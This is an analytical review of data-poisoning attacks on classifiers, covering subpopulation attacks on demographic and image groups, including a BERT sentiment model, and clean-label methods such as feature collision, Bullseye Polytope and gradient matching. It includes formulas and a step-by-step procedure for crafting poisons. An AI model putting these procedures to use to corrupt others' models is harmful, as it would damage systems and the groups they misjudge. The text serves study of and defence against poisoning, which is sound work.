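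Chance also explains why the damage sometimes fell as the attacker added more poison. With FeatureMatch on UCI Adult, accuracy on the worst-hit group fell by 31.1 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.5, 46.7 per cent at 1 and 25 per cent at 2. Doubling the number of wrong labels should not make a model more accurate on the group, so differences of this size between single groups mean little.

### Annotated groups against clusters

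FeatureMatch caused less damage than ClusterMatch on both datasets where the researchers could use both methods. These are the results at a poisoning rate of 2:

| Dataset | Method | Worst group | Mean of worst 5 | Mean of worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, last layer | FeatureMatch | 40.0% | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| UTKFace, last layer | ClusterMatch | 55.6% | 33.5% | 29.4% |
| UCI Adult | FeatureMatch | 25.0% | 19.5% | 16.0% |
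| UCI Adult | ClusterMatch | 66.7% | 36.7% | 22.4% |

The UTKFace comparison is biased towards ClusterMatch because it uses the ten worst groups of each kind. Those ten are at least half of the annotated groups (there were at most 20) but only a tenth of the 100 clusters. The clusters would therefore look more vulnerable even if the two kinds of group were equally vulnerable.

The 40 per cent figure for FeatureMatch on faces is also shaky. According to the introduction, this attack used 12 poisons, which at a rate of 2 would mean the group had six members in the training set. The damage was exactly 40 per cent at all three rates, as it would be if the test group had five people and the model got two of them wrong each time.

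Jagielski and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their 2019 workshop paper on finance. They used UCI Adult, a network with 10 hidden units, and training, auxiliary and test sets of about 7,800 people each. After dropping groups with fewer than 10 or more than 100 auxiliary members, they had 35 annotated groups and 31 clusters. The two methods therefore had about the same number of chances to produce a high figure. The researchers averaged each result over three trials:

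| Groups averaged | Method | Damage at rate 1/3 | Damage at rate 1 | Damage at rate 2 | Highest collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 | FeatureMatch | 13.7% | 24.4% | 44.4% | 0.9% |
| Worst 1 | ClusterMatch | 36.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Worst 6 | FeatureMatch | 9.4% | 16.9% | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Worst 6 | ClusterMatch | 31.0% | 42.7% | 39.8% | 2.4% |

Clusters were still clearly easier to attack, especially with little poison. *Fragile Giants* found the same pattern in 2024. This is probably because a network already represents a cluster's examples in similar ways, while people with the same race, gender and education can differ in everything else that predicts income. However, ClusterMatch also caused more collateral damage.

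In the most striking result from 2019, the model's accuracy on a cluster of 47 people fell from 100 to 7.74 per cent, a target damage of 92.3 per cent. The attacker had added 78 poisons, just under 1 per cent of the training set, which is a poisoning rate of 5/3 (poisons per person in the cluster). At a rate of 2, the highest damage in any cluster was 66.7 per cent, so the model must have been more accurate on the same 47 people when more poison was added, and an attacker could not rely on achieving the higher damage.

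The workshop paper's text also reports that 10 poisons reduced one group's accuracy from 100 to 39.22 per cent, but its table gives the starting accuracy as 82.35 per cent. Using the table's figure, the loss is about 43 points instead of 61, which is still large for so few poisons. The experiment is indirect evidence about finance, because it involves predicting income from demographic data, not lending or fraud.

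### Where the clusters come from

Jagielski and colleagues compared clusters formed from the raw pixels with clusters formed from each layer of the small CIFAR-10 network. In the 2021 version, the average damage to the five worst groups was 18.7 per cent with raw pixels and 32.7 per cent with the last layer.

The network groups images most closely by its output categories in the last layer, so neighbours there tend to get the same answer, and changing the answer for one is more likely to affect the others. But vulnerability did not rise steadily with depth. In the 2020 version, where all the figures are lower, clusters from the third layer were no more vulnerable than clusters from raw pixels (7.3 per cent for both), while the last layer reached 12.3 per cent.

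When Jagielski and colleagues formed the clusters with a different architecture from the victim's, the damage fell to about 16 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can still flip labels, because making the poisons doesn't require a model, but he chooses his target less well.

### Damage outside the group

The researchers averaged the collateral damage over the five worst groups at a poisoning rate of 1. In the 2020 version, this average was 1.4 per cent for the small CIFAR-10 network, 1.3 per cent for the fine-tuned VGG-16 and 1.4 per cent for UCI Adult. On UTKFace, it was 0.3 per cent with the last layer retrained and 2.9 per cent with all layers fine-tuned.

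For IMDB, the figures were −0.25 per cent when the researchers retrained only BERT's last block and classifier, and 0.05 per cent when they fine-tuned all of BERT. A negative value means that the model did slightly better on other reviews after the attack. Nothing suggests that the wrong labels taught it anything useful, so the quarter-point gain is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

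The five worst groups for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 each had about 181 training images, which corresponds to about 72 test images. Damage of 61.6 per cent would add about 45 errors among those test images, and collateral damage of 1.3 per cent would add about 129 among the other 9,928. Overall accuracy would fall by about 1.7 points, and nearly three quarters of the new errors would be outside the targeted group. A developer who knew the model's usual accuracy might notice the drop but could not tell from it which group was under attack.

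### Optimising the poisons

An attacker can make mislabelled images more effective by also changing their pixels. Jagielski and colleagues tried two ways to do this. They tested both only on images, because an attacker can change a pixel value slightly but cannot do the same to a word or a marital status.

One way uses influence functions, which Koh and Liang had applied to attacks on single images. An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if the training set contained one more example, without training the model again. Let $L_t$ be the average loss on the attacker's known members when they carry the wrong label. He wants this loss to be low. Adding one poison $(x_p,y_p)$ to $n$ training examples changes it by about

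$$\Delta L_t\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L_t^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell\big(f_\theta(x_p),y_p\big)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the poison's loss, and the poison pulls the parameters in the opposite direction. The first gradient shows whether a move in that direction lowers the attacker's loss. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse reduces the effect in directions where the training loss rises steeply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place there. The attacker changes the pixels of $x_p$ to make $\Delta L_t$ more negative, recalculates, and repeats.

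Calculations with $H^{-1}$ are slow because $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter that the victim trains. The researchers' other method, gradient optimisation, is a faster approximation. The simplest such approximation leaves out $H^{-1}$, so the attacker only has to compare the directions of the poison's and the target's gradients.

The table shows the average damage for the ten UTKFace groups used in these tests:

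| Model | Method | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last layer | Label flipping | 3.2% | 8.4% | 12.2% |
| VGG-16, last layer | Gradient optimisation | 4.9% | 15.5% | 20.6% |
| VGG-16, all layers | Label flipping | 13.4% | 23.5% | 31.8% |
| VGG-16, all layers | Gradient optimisation | 13.1% | 18.2% | 18.5% |

When the victim retrained only the last layer, gradient optimisation did nearly twice as much damage as label flipping at a poisoning rate of 1. Influence functions did more than four times as much, at 38.6 per cent. Label flipping alone caused only 12.2 per cent damage at twice that rate, so an attacker who can add few examples gains a lot from optimising them.

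Influence functions took much more computing time than gradient optimisation. They took an average of 5.4 hours for 250 iterations, or about 78 seconds per iteration, while gradient optimisation took about 40 seconds for 50 iterations. An attacker would need more than three weeks to try influence functions on all 100 clusters with the same hardware.

Neither method worked when the victim fine-tuned the whole network. Gradient optimisation took about 55 seconds but made the attack weaker than plain label flipping. Influence functions did not finish their first iteration within the five-minute limit, and at that rate each attack would have taken more than a day. Speed was probably not the only obstacle, because the formula assumes that the parameters move only slightly and that the loss near them has a simple bowl shape. These conditions nearly hold when one layer is retrained, but not when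 millions of parameters are fine-tuned. Jagielski and colleagues cite a finding by Basu and colleagues that influence functions are unreliable in deep networks.

The researchers also used influence functions to repeat Koh and Liang's dog experiment with photographs from a public collection of cats and dogs. They formed ten sets of 30 dogs at random and ten with ClusterMatch, and attacked each set with a single optimised image. The model misclassified every dog in the most vulnerable set of each kind. Across the five most vulnerable sets of each kind, it misclassified an average of 60 per cent of the dogs in the clusters but 24 per cent in the random sets, so the other four of those five random sets averaged only 5 per cent.

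Successful attacks on clusters took about 250 iterations, compared with 380 for random sets and 2,000 in Koh and Liang's experiment. This cut the running time from roughly four hours to half an hour. Some of the improvement over Koh and Liang's experiment came from using photographs that were easier to attack. Severi and Oprea describe a similar comparison, in which the best result was 95.1 per cent for the subpopulation attack and 30 per cent for Witches' Brew.

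### Harm to demographic groups

In one FeatureMatch attack on UCI Adult, the model's accuracy for a demographic group fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent. A lender using such a model to estimate income would misjudge nearly one in four members of the group instead of about one in twelve.

On UTKFace, accuracy fell by 15.2 per cent for white people aged 30 to 45 and by more for another demographic group. The face model receives only pixels, so Jagielski and colleagues take the attack's success as a sign that the network learns age and race on its own. If so, a developer cannot protect a group by removing its demographic labels from the training data.

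ClusterMatch can have similar effects without the attacker intending them, because the most vulnerable cluster may consist mostly of people of similar age, gender and skin colour.

In the 2019 study, five of the six groups that FeatureMatch harmed most consisted of white men with little education, and the sixth of white women with the highest level of education. After the attack, the model predicted higher incomes for the men and lower incomes for the women. Jagielski and colleagues interpret this as evidence of existing biases in the dataset, in favour of white men and against women.

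The experiment does not fully support that interpretation. In the 2019 attack, each poison has the opposite of its true label. Most people in the dataset with little education probably have low incomes, so flipping their labels teaches the model to predict high ones. The same procedure lowers predictions for highly educated women if most of them have high incomes. The attack alone could therefore explain the direction of the errors. The size limits may also have affected which groups were listed, because any combination of race, gender and education with fewer than 10 people was excluded.

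## How are correctly labelled images altered to attack a whole group?

An attacker who cannot control the labels has to use clean-label poisons. In the road-sign example, these are slightly altered, correctly labelled photographs of speed-limit signs, and none of them shows the stop sign that the attacker wants the model to misread.

### Why an exact solution costs too much

Chen and colleagues' objective averages the loss for the attacker's class $y_{\text{adv}}$ over every possible view of the target. In practice, the attacker averages it over the $m$ known members $x^t_1,\dots,x^t_m$. Minimising either average is a two-level (bilevel) problem, because the attacker's minimisation contains the victim's. The pixel changes $\Delta$ affect the target's loss only through the parameters that the victim's training produces, so to tell whether making one pixel brighter would help, the attacker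 has to predict how the whole training run would end.

The attacker can calculate this in principle, but each training step depends on both the poisons and the parameters left by the previous step, so he would have to trace the effect of each pixel back through every step. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) trained their victim models for 40 epochs, or passes through the training set, with batches of 128 images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 15,600 steps. An attacker who adjusted the pixels 250 times would have to trace nearly four million steps. The answer would also be exact only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the batches, neither of which he knows.

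Researchers have solved the problem directly for small models such as logistic regression. For deep networks, the 2020 attack MetaPoison simulates only two training steps and averages the result over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it takes as much computation as roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, enough to train a CIFAR-10 model more than 200 times. They also estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor.

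Some attacks need less computation because they don't predict the training run. The attacker first trains a surrogate model, then uses it to compare the features or gradients of the poisons with those of the target. Both approaches are still in use. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, treats two feature-based attacks and one gradient-based attack as representative of clean-label targeted poisoning.

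### Matching the features of one image

The last layer of a classifier computes its scores from the values in the layer before it, which researchers call features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$. Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $x^b$ of the attacker's class and look for a poison that solves

$$x^p=\arg\min_x\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x^b\|^2$$

The first term makes the poison's features resemble those of the target image $x^t$. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the base image, so that a person still labels it correctly. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that lowers the first term and a weighted average that moves the image back towards the base.

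The method is called feature collision because the poison and the target are almost identical in feature space. If the victim retrains only the last layer, $\phi$ stays fixed. The model learns to put the poison in its labelled class, and it usually puts the target there too because their features are so similar. In a test on a dog-versus-fish classifier, the attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets with one poison per target. The retrained layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. The attack would probably fail on some targets if the victim had more training data.

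Feature collision is much less effective when the victim retrains the whole network. The early layers then adapt, moving the poison's features back among those of its own class, while the target's features stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues countered this by blending a faint copy of the target into about 50 poison images, and succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time.

The attacker also has to know $\phi$, because two images with nearly equal features in one network can have quite different features in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surrounded the target with several poisons instead of moving each poison onto it. Their attack, Convex Polytope, tries to make the target's features a weighted average of the features of $k$ poisons:

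$$\phi(x^t)\approx\sum_{l=1}^{k}c_l\,\phi(x^p_l),\qquad c_l\ge0,\quad\sum_{l=1}^{k}c_l=1$$

To see why this helps, subtract the score of the true class from the score of the attacker's class. In a linear last layer, the difference has the form $w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, and at a weighted average of the poisons it equals

$$w\cdot\sum_l c_l\,\phi(x^p_l)+b=\sum_l c_l\big(w\cdot\phi(x^p_l)+b\big)$$

If the model puts every poison in the attacker's class, every bracket on the right is positive, so the sum is positive too. The same holds for every other class, so the model has to put the target in the attacker's class. The poisons can therefore lie some distance from the target, and they show fewer traces of it than poisons made by feature collision. When Zhu and colleagues used feature collision to make a model classify a fish as a hook, a fish's tail was visible in one of the altered pictures of hooks.

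The guarantee holds only if the target lies among the poisons in the victim's network and the victim's model classifies all the poisons as labelled. *Bullseye Polytope* addresses the first condition. In Convex Polytope, the attacker gains nothing by moving the target further inside once it has crossed the edge of the region between the poisons, so a small difference between the surrogate and the victim's network can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* gives all the poisons the same weight, $1/k$, which places the target near their centre. When the researchers tried nine sets of unequal weights, the more uneven sets generally did worse.

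Fixing the weights also saves most of the computing time. With 18 surrogates, Convex Polytope took about 17 hours to make five poisons, and 15 of those hours went into finding the weights. The basic version of *Bullseye Polytope* took 47 minutes.

The second condition often fails. After fine-tuning on five poisons, the victims' models classified only about 84 per cent of the poisons as labelled. The researchers attribute most failed attacks to correctly labelled images of the target's class in the victim's data, which were very close to the target and outweighed the poisons. Using ten poisons instead of five raised the success rate from 42.5 to 57.75 per cent. The poisons' mean features did not generally match the target any better, so the additional poisons probably helped by outnumbering the clean images nearby.

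### Matching the mean of several views

An attack that uses the mean of the poisons is easy to extend to a group. In its multi-target mode, *Bullseye Polytope* also replaces the features of the single target with the mean over the known members:

$$\min_{x^p_1,\dots,x^p_k}\;\sum_i\frac{\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_i(x^t_j)-\frac1k\sum_{l=1}^{k}\phi_i(x^p_l)\Big\|^2}{\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_i(x^t_j)\Big\|^2}$$

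The sum runs over the surrogates, and the denominator keeps a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. As before, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$.

The justification for using means is a theorem that two distributions with the same mean features are identical if the features are descriptive enough. Five poisons and a trained network's features don't meet that condition, so the means can match even when the images differ. Suppose two views of a car have the features (0, 2) and (2, 0), and every poison has the features (1, 1). The means match, but no poison is close to either view. With a linear last layer, the attacker's class score minus the true class score at (1, 1) is the average of that difference at the two views. If the model puts (1, 1) in the attacker's class, the difference must be positive for at least one view, but it could be negative for the other.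 The method therefore works best when the views already have similar features.

An attacker could also pair each poison with a single image. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), a backdoor attack on speech classifiers, takes many recordings that contain a trigger, uses their features as anchors, and moves each poison towards one anchor. Using many anchors covers a varied group better, but each anchor gets fewer poisons.

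The researchers tested the multi-target mode on cars from the Multi-View Car dataset, using models trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the 14 cars that clean models classified correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The models most often misclassified cars as ships, so the researchers chose "frog" as the attacker's class to avoid counting natural mistakes as successes. The attacker had between one and ten views, evenly spaced around the car, and always made five poisons.

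When the victim retrained only the last layer, the attack using five known views succeeded on 49.56 per cent of unseen views, over 16 percentage points more than with one known view. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, using five views instead of one raised the success rate by 12 points. The number of poisons was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the additional views. The known views were evenly spaced, which favoured the attack because it left no large gap in the rotation.

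The attacker also had the advantage of knowing the dataset on which the victim's network had originally trained. In separate tests on single images, the success rate fell to between 20 and 25 per cent when the surrogates shared no training images with that network. The attacker could also change each colour value by up to 0.1 of its range, or about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, which *Bullseye Polytope* acknowledges produces noticeable noise. Lowering the limit to 0.03 reduced success on single images from 42.5 to 33 per cent.

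The poisons were "clean-label" in the sense that their labels were correct before the images were altered. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter test of whether people would give the altered example the same label. Collecting human labels takes a lot of work, so most researchers limit the visible change instead.

These tests weaken the claim by Chen and colleagues to be the first to study physical variations of a target. Chen and colleagues even followed *Bullseye Polytope* in giving the attacker ten views of a car. But *Bullseye Polytope* tested its multi-target mode only on changes of angle and only on pretrained models, while Chen and colleagues attacked models trained from scratch.

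### Matching gradients

A network trained from scratch starts without useful features, and its features keep changing until training ends. Images whose features match in the surrogate may therefore never match in the victim's network. Geiping and colleagues match gradients instead, because gradients determine how training changes the parameters.

The aim is for correctly labelled images to push the parameters the same way as mislabelled photographs of the stop sign would. For $k$ poisons with pixel changes $\delta_i$, he wants

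$$\underbrace{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^p_i+\delta_i),y_{\text{adv}}\big)}_{g_p}\;\approx\;\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^t_j),y_{\text{adv}}\big)}_{g_t}$$

The poisons and the known members are both given the label $y_{\text{adv}}$, which is correct for the poisons, since they really are speed-limit signs, but wrong for the known members. The attacker adds only the poisons to the training set and uses the known members to compute the gradient that the poisons should imitate.

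A training step along the poisons' gradient changes the average loss $L_t$ on the known members by approximately

$$L_t(\theta-\eta\,g_p)-L_t(\theta)\approx-\eta\;g_t\cdot g_p$$

The loss falls if the dot product $g_t\cdot g_p$ is positive, meaning the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. In real training, the clean images also contribute to each step and usually far outnumber the poisons.

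Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss on the target keeps falling if the steps are small enough and the gradient of the whole training set stays within 90 degrees of the target's. The second condition isn't guaranteed, because the attacker aligns the gradients only for the parameters of a finished surrogate, while the victim starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of others. When the researchers trained a ResNet-18 with the poisons in the training set, the average angle stayed below 90 degrees throughout. With clean data, it started below 90 degrees and then rose above, so ordinary training made the mistake less likely.

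The attack measures the angle between the gradients and adjusts the poisons' pixels 250 times to reduce it. The attacker repeats this from eight random starting points and keeps the best set of poisons. With only 50 adjustments, the success rate fell from about 91 to 40 per cent. The attacker also has to allow for the victim randomly flipping and cropping images. In tests on CIFAR-10, poisons made without flips and crops succeeded every time against a victim who didn't use them, but only 32.5 per cent of the time against one who did. Randomly flipping and cropping the poisons while making them raised that rate to about 91 per cent.

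To compare the approaches, Geiping and colleagues put the objectives of the two feature-based attacks into their own program. Each figure below is the success rate on ten single-image targets, with eight models trained from scratch for each target:

| What the poisons match | Small network, $\epsilon=32$ | ResNet-18, $\epsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| The target's gradient | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| The target's features, through the poisons' mean | 78.75% | 3.75% |
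| The target's features, with each poison separately | 52.50% | 1.25% |

Matching features nearly always failed on the deeper network. The program used one surrogate, while *Bullseye Polytope* normally uses 12 or 18, so the comparison understates what that attack can do. A benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where *Bullseye Polytope* succeeded in 2.33 per cent of trials and gradient matching in 26 per cent. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, *Bullseye Polytope* did better, with 44 per cent to gradient matching's 32 per cent. Feature matching can therefore work on models trained from scratch, but it is much less dependable.

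Gradient matching is also practical for large datasets, because the attacker computes gradients only for the poisons and the target, not for the whole training set. For ImageNet, he can download a pretrained surrogate and finish in less than four hours of processor time.

Most of the tests in *Witches' Brew* use a single target image, but a few attack several unrelated images at once. When the attacker altered 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, the success rate per image was 90 per cent for one target, 65 per cent for two and about 36 per cent for four. Altering more of the data did not fully make up for the drop. The rate was 65 per cent with four targets and 4 per cent of the data altered, and 31 per cent with six targets and 6 per cent altered.

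A small example shows why unrelated targets are harder to attack together. If two targets have the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 10), the mean is (5, 5), which is 45 degrees from both and shorter than either. If the gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), the mean is (10, 0), which is less than six degrees from each. Views of one car presumably resemble the second case, so poisons that match the mean gradient also come close to matching the gradient of each view.

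### Direction and length

The angle between two gradients does not depend on their lengths. Chen and colleagues argue that an attack on a group has to match length too, because correctly labelled poisons tend to have short gradients. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the labelled class is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that class. The derivative is −0.01 for a correctly labelled speed-limit sign that the model recognises with a probability of 0.99, and −0.99 for a stop sign labelled "speed limit" if the model gives that label a probability of 0.01. Other factors also affect the gradient of the whole network, but the mislabelled image usually has a much longer gradient.

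They compare four losses that an attacker could minimise. The first two are the cosine distance, which measures direction alone and is the one Geiping and colleagues normally use, and the squared Euclidean distance:

$$D_{\cos}=1-\frac{g_p\cdot g_t}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_t\|},\qquad D_{\text{ED}}=\|g_p-g_t\|^2$$

The other two combine them, as a normalised sum and as a product:

$$D_{\text{add}}=\frac{\sqrt{D_{\text{ED}}}}{\|g_t\|}+D_{\cos},\qquad D_{\text{mul}}=D_{\text{ED}}\cdot D_{\cos}$$

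Suppose a model has two parameters and the target's gradient is $g_t=(6,8)$, which has length 10. The table gives the four losses for four possible poison gradients. The last column is the dot product of each poison gradient with $g_t$, which is proportional to how much one small step lowers the target's loss.

| Poison gradient $g_p$ | Length | $D_{\cos}$ | $D_{\text{ED}}$ | $D_{\text{add}}$ | $D_{\text{mul}}$ | $g_t\cdot g_p$ |
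|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 81 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 |
| (8, 6) | 10 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 96 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.04 | 81.8 | 0.94 | 3.27 | 9.6 |

The first two gradients point in exactly the same direction, and both have a cosine distance of 0, but the second is a tenth as long and has a tenth of the effect. The third is about 16 degrees off but nearly ten times as effective as the second. An attacker who minimises cosine distance would choose the second over the third.

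Euclidean distance and the normalised sum both rank the third gradient ahead of the second. The product does not, because it is 0 whenever the directions match perfectly. This is unlikely to matter in practice, since small pixel changes will almost never produce a perfect match across millions of parameters. When the directions differ, the product depends on length, so it is ten times larger for the fourth gradient than for the third, although their cosine distances are equal.

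The two distances also differ greatly in scale. On ResNet-18, the squared Euclidean distance is usually above 10,000, while the cosine distance cannot exceed 2. The cosine distance would have little effect in a plain sum, so the normalised sum divides by the length of $g_t$. The product needs no such correction, because halving either distance halves the product. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, minimising the product matched the direction better, while minimising the sum gave a smaller Euclidean distance.

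Cosine distance compares only the direction of gradients, while Euclidean distance also reflects their length, and which works better depends on the network and the dataset. For single-image targets and a ResNet-18 of normal width, Geiping and colleagues found that using Euclidean instead of cosine distance lowered the success rate from about 91 to 61 per cent. Euclidean distance did better only in networks with less than a quarter of the usual width. With views of cars as targets, Chen and colleagues found that Euclidean distance beat cosine distance on CIFAR-10 and lost to it on ImageNet, while the product of the two beat both in each of their main comparisons. They also derived a condition under which longer poison gradients lower the loss on images similar to the known members of the group.

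### The complete attack

Chen and colleagues combine these parts in the following procedure. The numbers are for CIFAR-10:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on the clean training set.
2. He selects 500 training images of his chosen class, which is 1 per cent of the set, and adds random changes within the bound of 16.
3. He labels the known members with the attacker's class and averages their gradients to get $g_t$. He flips and crops the poisons at random and averages their gradients to get $g_p$.
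4. He calculates the loss, normally the product, and changes the poisons' pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. The surrogate's parameters stay fixed.
5. He projects the changes back into the bound. If a colour value has moved by 19, he reduces the change to 16.
6. He repeats steps 3 to 5 until he has made 250 updates. After updates 50, 100, 150 and 200, he retrains the surrogate on the training set with the current poisons in it.

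The retraining in step 6 comes from an earlier backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent. Without it, the attacker adapts his poisons to a model that has never trained on them, even though the victim's model will train on them. Once the poisons begin to work, the gradients change. For example, the model may already put some views of the car in the attacker's class while still classifying others correctly. The misclassified views then have small gradients, so $g_t$ comes mostly from the remaining views. By retraining, the attacker can see where his current poisons fail and use the next 50 updates on those views.

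Retraining thus reintroduces part of the two-level problem, since the attacker observes the result of training a few times instead of predicting it at every update. If each retraining takes 40 epochs, as the victim's training does, he needs about 200 epochs for the surrogate. That is about five times as many as training one model takes, but far fewer than the 8,900 epochs of MetaPoison.

Chen and colleagues found that the success rate on groups rose with the number of retrainings. But when the target was a single image, retraining lowered the average success rate from 38 to about 24 per cent. They do not explain this difference. One possible reason is that a single image provides no useful gradient once the retrained surrogate misclassifies it, so the remaining updates have little to match. In a group, some views are probably still classified correctly, and their gradients can guide the next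 updates.

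## How often does the attack succeed on viewpoints and birds the attacker never saw?

Before designing their own attack, Chen and colleagues tested Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues, using one known view of a car. They measured its success on ranges of nine neighbouring views, and it worked well mainly in the range that contained the known view.

The photographs come from the *Multi-View Car Dataset* made by EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. It has one picture for about every three or four degrees of a car's rotation. Nine neighbouring pictures therefore span about 30 degrees, so a single known view gave the attacker roughly a twelfth of a full rotation.

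An attacker who knows one view succeeds more often when the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network than when the victim trains from scratch. With one known view, *Bullseye Polytope* succeeded 51 per cent of the time in the fine-tuning setting.

### Ten known views of a car

In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker gets ten photographs of a car from different angles. He alters 500 CIFAR-10 images of his chosen class, changing each colour value by at most 16. These images make up 1 per cent of the training set and 10 per cent of that class. His surrogate model has the same architecture as the victim's, and both he and the victim apply random flips and crops.

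The researchers ran each attack with ten random seeds and trained eight victim models on each set of poisons. They formally define success over known and unseen views together, but in these experiments they tested only on photographs the attacker did not have.

The table shows the success rate for each loss an attacker can minimise when matching gradients. ConvNet64 is a small network with five convolutional layers, and the other three are standard image classifiers.

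| Victim's network | No poison | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Normalised sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet64 | 0.00% | 30.38% | 75.43% | 82.30% | 76.48% |
| VGG11 | 0.67% | 75.15% | 77.30% | 80.18% | 84.44% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11% | 82.40% | 87.29% | 88.85% | 90.13% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.64% | 67.03% | 68.09% | 73.69% | 81.87% |

Unpoisoned models almost never put the cars in the attacker's class, so the poison causes nearly all of these errors. Overall accuracy hardly changed. With the product, ResNet-18's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images fell from 92.15 to 91.99 per cent, or 16 more errors in 10,000 images, and the largest drop was 0.30 points, for ConvNet64.

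Chen and colleagues report that their method outperforms cosine distance by 19.49 per cent, which is the average gain in percentage points over the four networks. More than half of that gain comes from ConvNet64, where cosine distance did very badly. The average gain on the other three networks is about 10.6 points. Their method also beat Euclidean distance, which Geiping and colleagues had already tried, by an average of 6.2 points over all four networks.

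The paper doesn't report the spread of these averages. Because eight models were trained on each set of poisons, each average rests on something closer to ten independent observations than to 80. If, for example, the success rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over ten seeds would have a standard error of nearly five points, more than the 2.84-point gap between the product and Euclidean distance on ResNet-18. Using the same targets for both losses would reduce this uncertainty. The product also beat cosine distance by more than seven points on every network, which is harder to attribute to chance.

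An average success rate also doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated at certain angles. This would matter in an attack on a stop sign, because an approaching car takes many pictures of the sign from similar angles. If the model still classified the sign correctly from the front, the attack would fail in nearly all of them.

### How different the unseen views are

Chen and colleagues write that they followed *Bullseye Polytope* in choosing the ten known views. That paper used one picture every $360/m$ degrees of rotation, where $m$ is the number of known views. If they copied this rule exactly, the known views were 36 degrees apart and no unseen view was more than about 18 degrees from a known one. The photographs were 3.6 degrees apart, so nine unseen views would lie between each pair of neighbouring known views, on average 10 degrees from the nearer one.

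These distances are small compared with the range over which the one-view attack works. If one known view affects a range of about 30 degrees, ten evenly spaced views affect about 300 of the 360 degrees. A success rate of 90 per cent is therefore mainly evidence that the attack works on views between the known ones. Researchers could test whether it works on more distant views by giving the attacker ten views of a car's left side and testing on the right side, but Chen and colleagues report no such experiment.

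Succeeding on viewpoints the attacker never saw is still an achievement, because one set of 500 poisons has to work for the car's whole rotation. With the same share of poisons, the attack on cars does much better than Geiping and colleagues did against four unrelated images, so the views of one car must have enough in common for the same poisons to affect them all.

The car photographs have to be shrunk to CIFAR-10's width of 32 pixels, which makes the views more alike. If a car seen from the side is 12 pixels deep at the image's scale, turning it by 3.6 degrees moves its near side by less than one pixel relative to its far side. Turning it by 10 degrees moves the near side by about two pixels.

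The unseen photographs also share their setting with the known ones. EPFL photographed the cars at the 2008 Geneva motor show as they turned in front of a camera on a tripod, with the focal length constant for each car. The pictures of one car therefore probably have similar lighting and much the same background. Chen and colleagues describe the background variation as moderate. The poisoned model may have partly learned to associate the exhibition stand with the attacker's class, and testing it on photographs of the same car on a street would show whether it did.

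Drivers mostly see a stop sign from the front, so its appearance varies less with rotation than with distance, weather and time of day, and the car photographs are a poor test of these other three factors.

### Birds the attacker never photographed

Interpolation between neighbouring angles cannot explain success on bird species. The unseen pictures mostly show other individuals in other poses, against backgrounds of their own. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker 20 photographs of one species and tested on the rest, with the same settings as for cars:

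| Loss | ConvNet | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 14.47% | 47.45% | 59.94% | 37.47% |
| Euclidean distance | 48.46% | 58.27% | 65.86% | 64.20% |
| Normalised sum | 49.85% | 56.10% | 69.10% | 58.35% |
| Product | 50.70% | 61.72% | 71.24% | 65.26% |

With the product, the attack's average success rate over the four networks is 62 per cent for birds and 83 per cent for cars. The rate for birds is about 21 points lower even though the attacker had twice as many photographs. The bird results are still the better evidence that the attack generalises, because the poisoned models misclassified most of the birds the attacker had never seen.

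On birds, the product did best on all four networks. It beat Euclidean distance by an average of only three points, and by about one on MobileNet-V2, but it beat cosine distance by an average of 22 points. The bird results therefore support matching the length of gradients as well as their direction, but they are only weak evidence of which way of combining the two is best.

The collection has only about 60 pictures of each species, so the attacker's 20 were a large share. The researchers excluded those 20 from the test, so including them in the attack does not inflate the success rate. But 20 pictures show much of the variety in such a small collection, and they would cover less of the species' variety in the wild.

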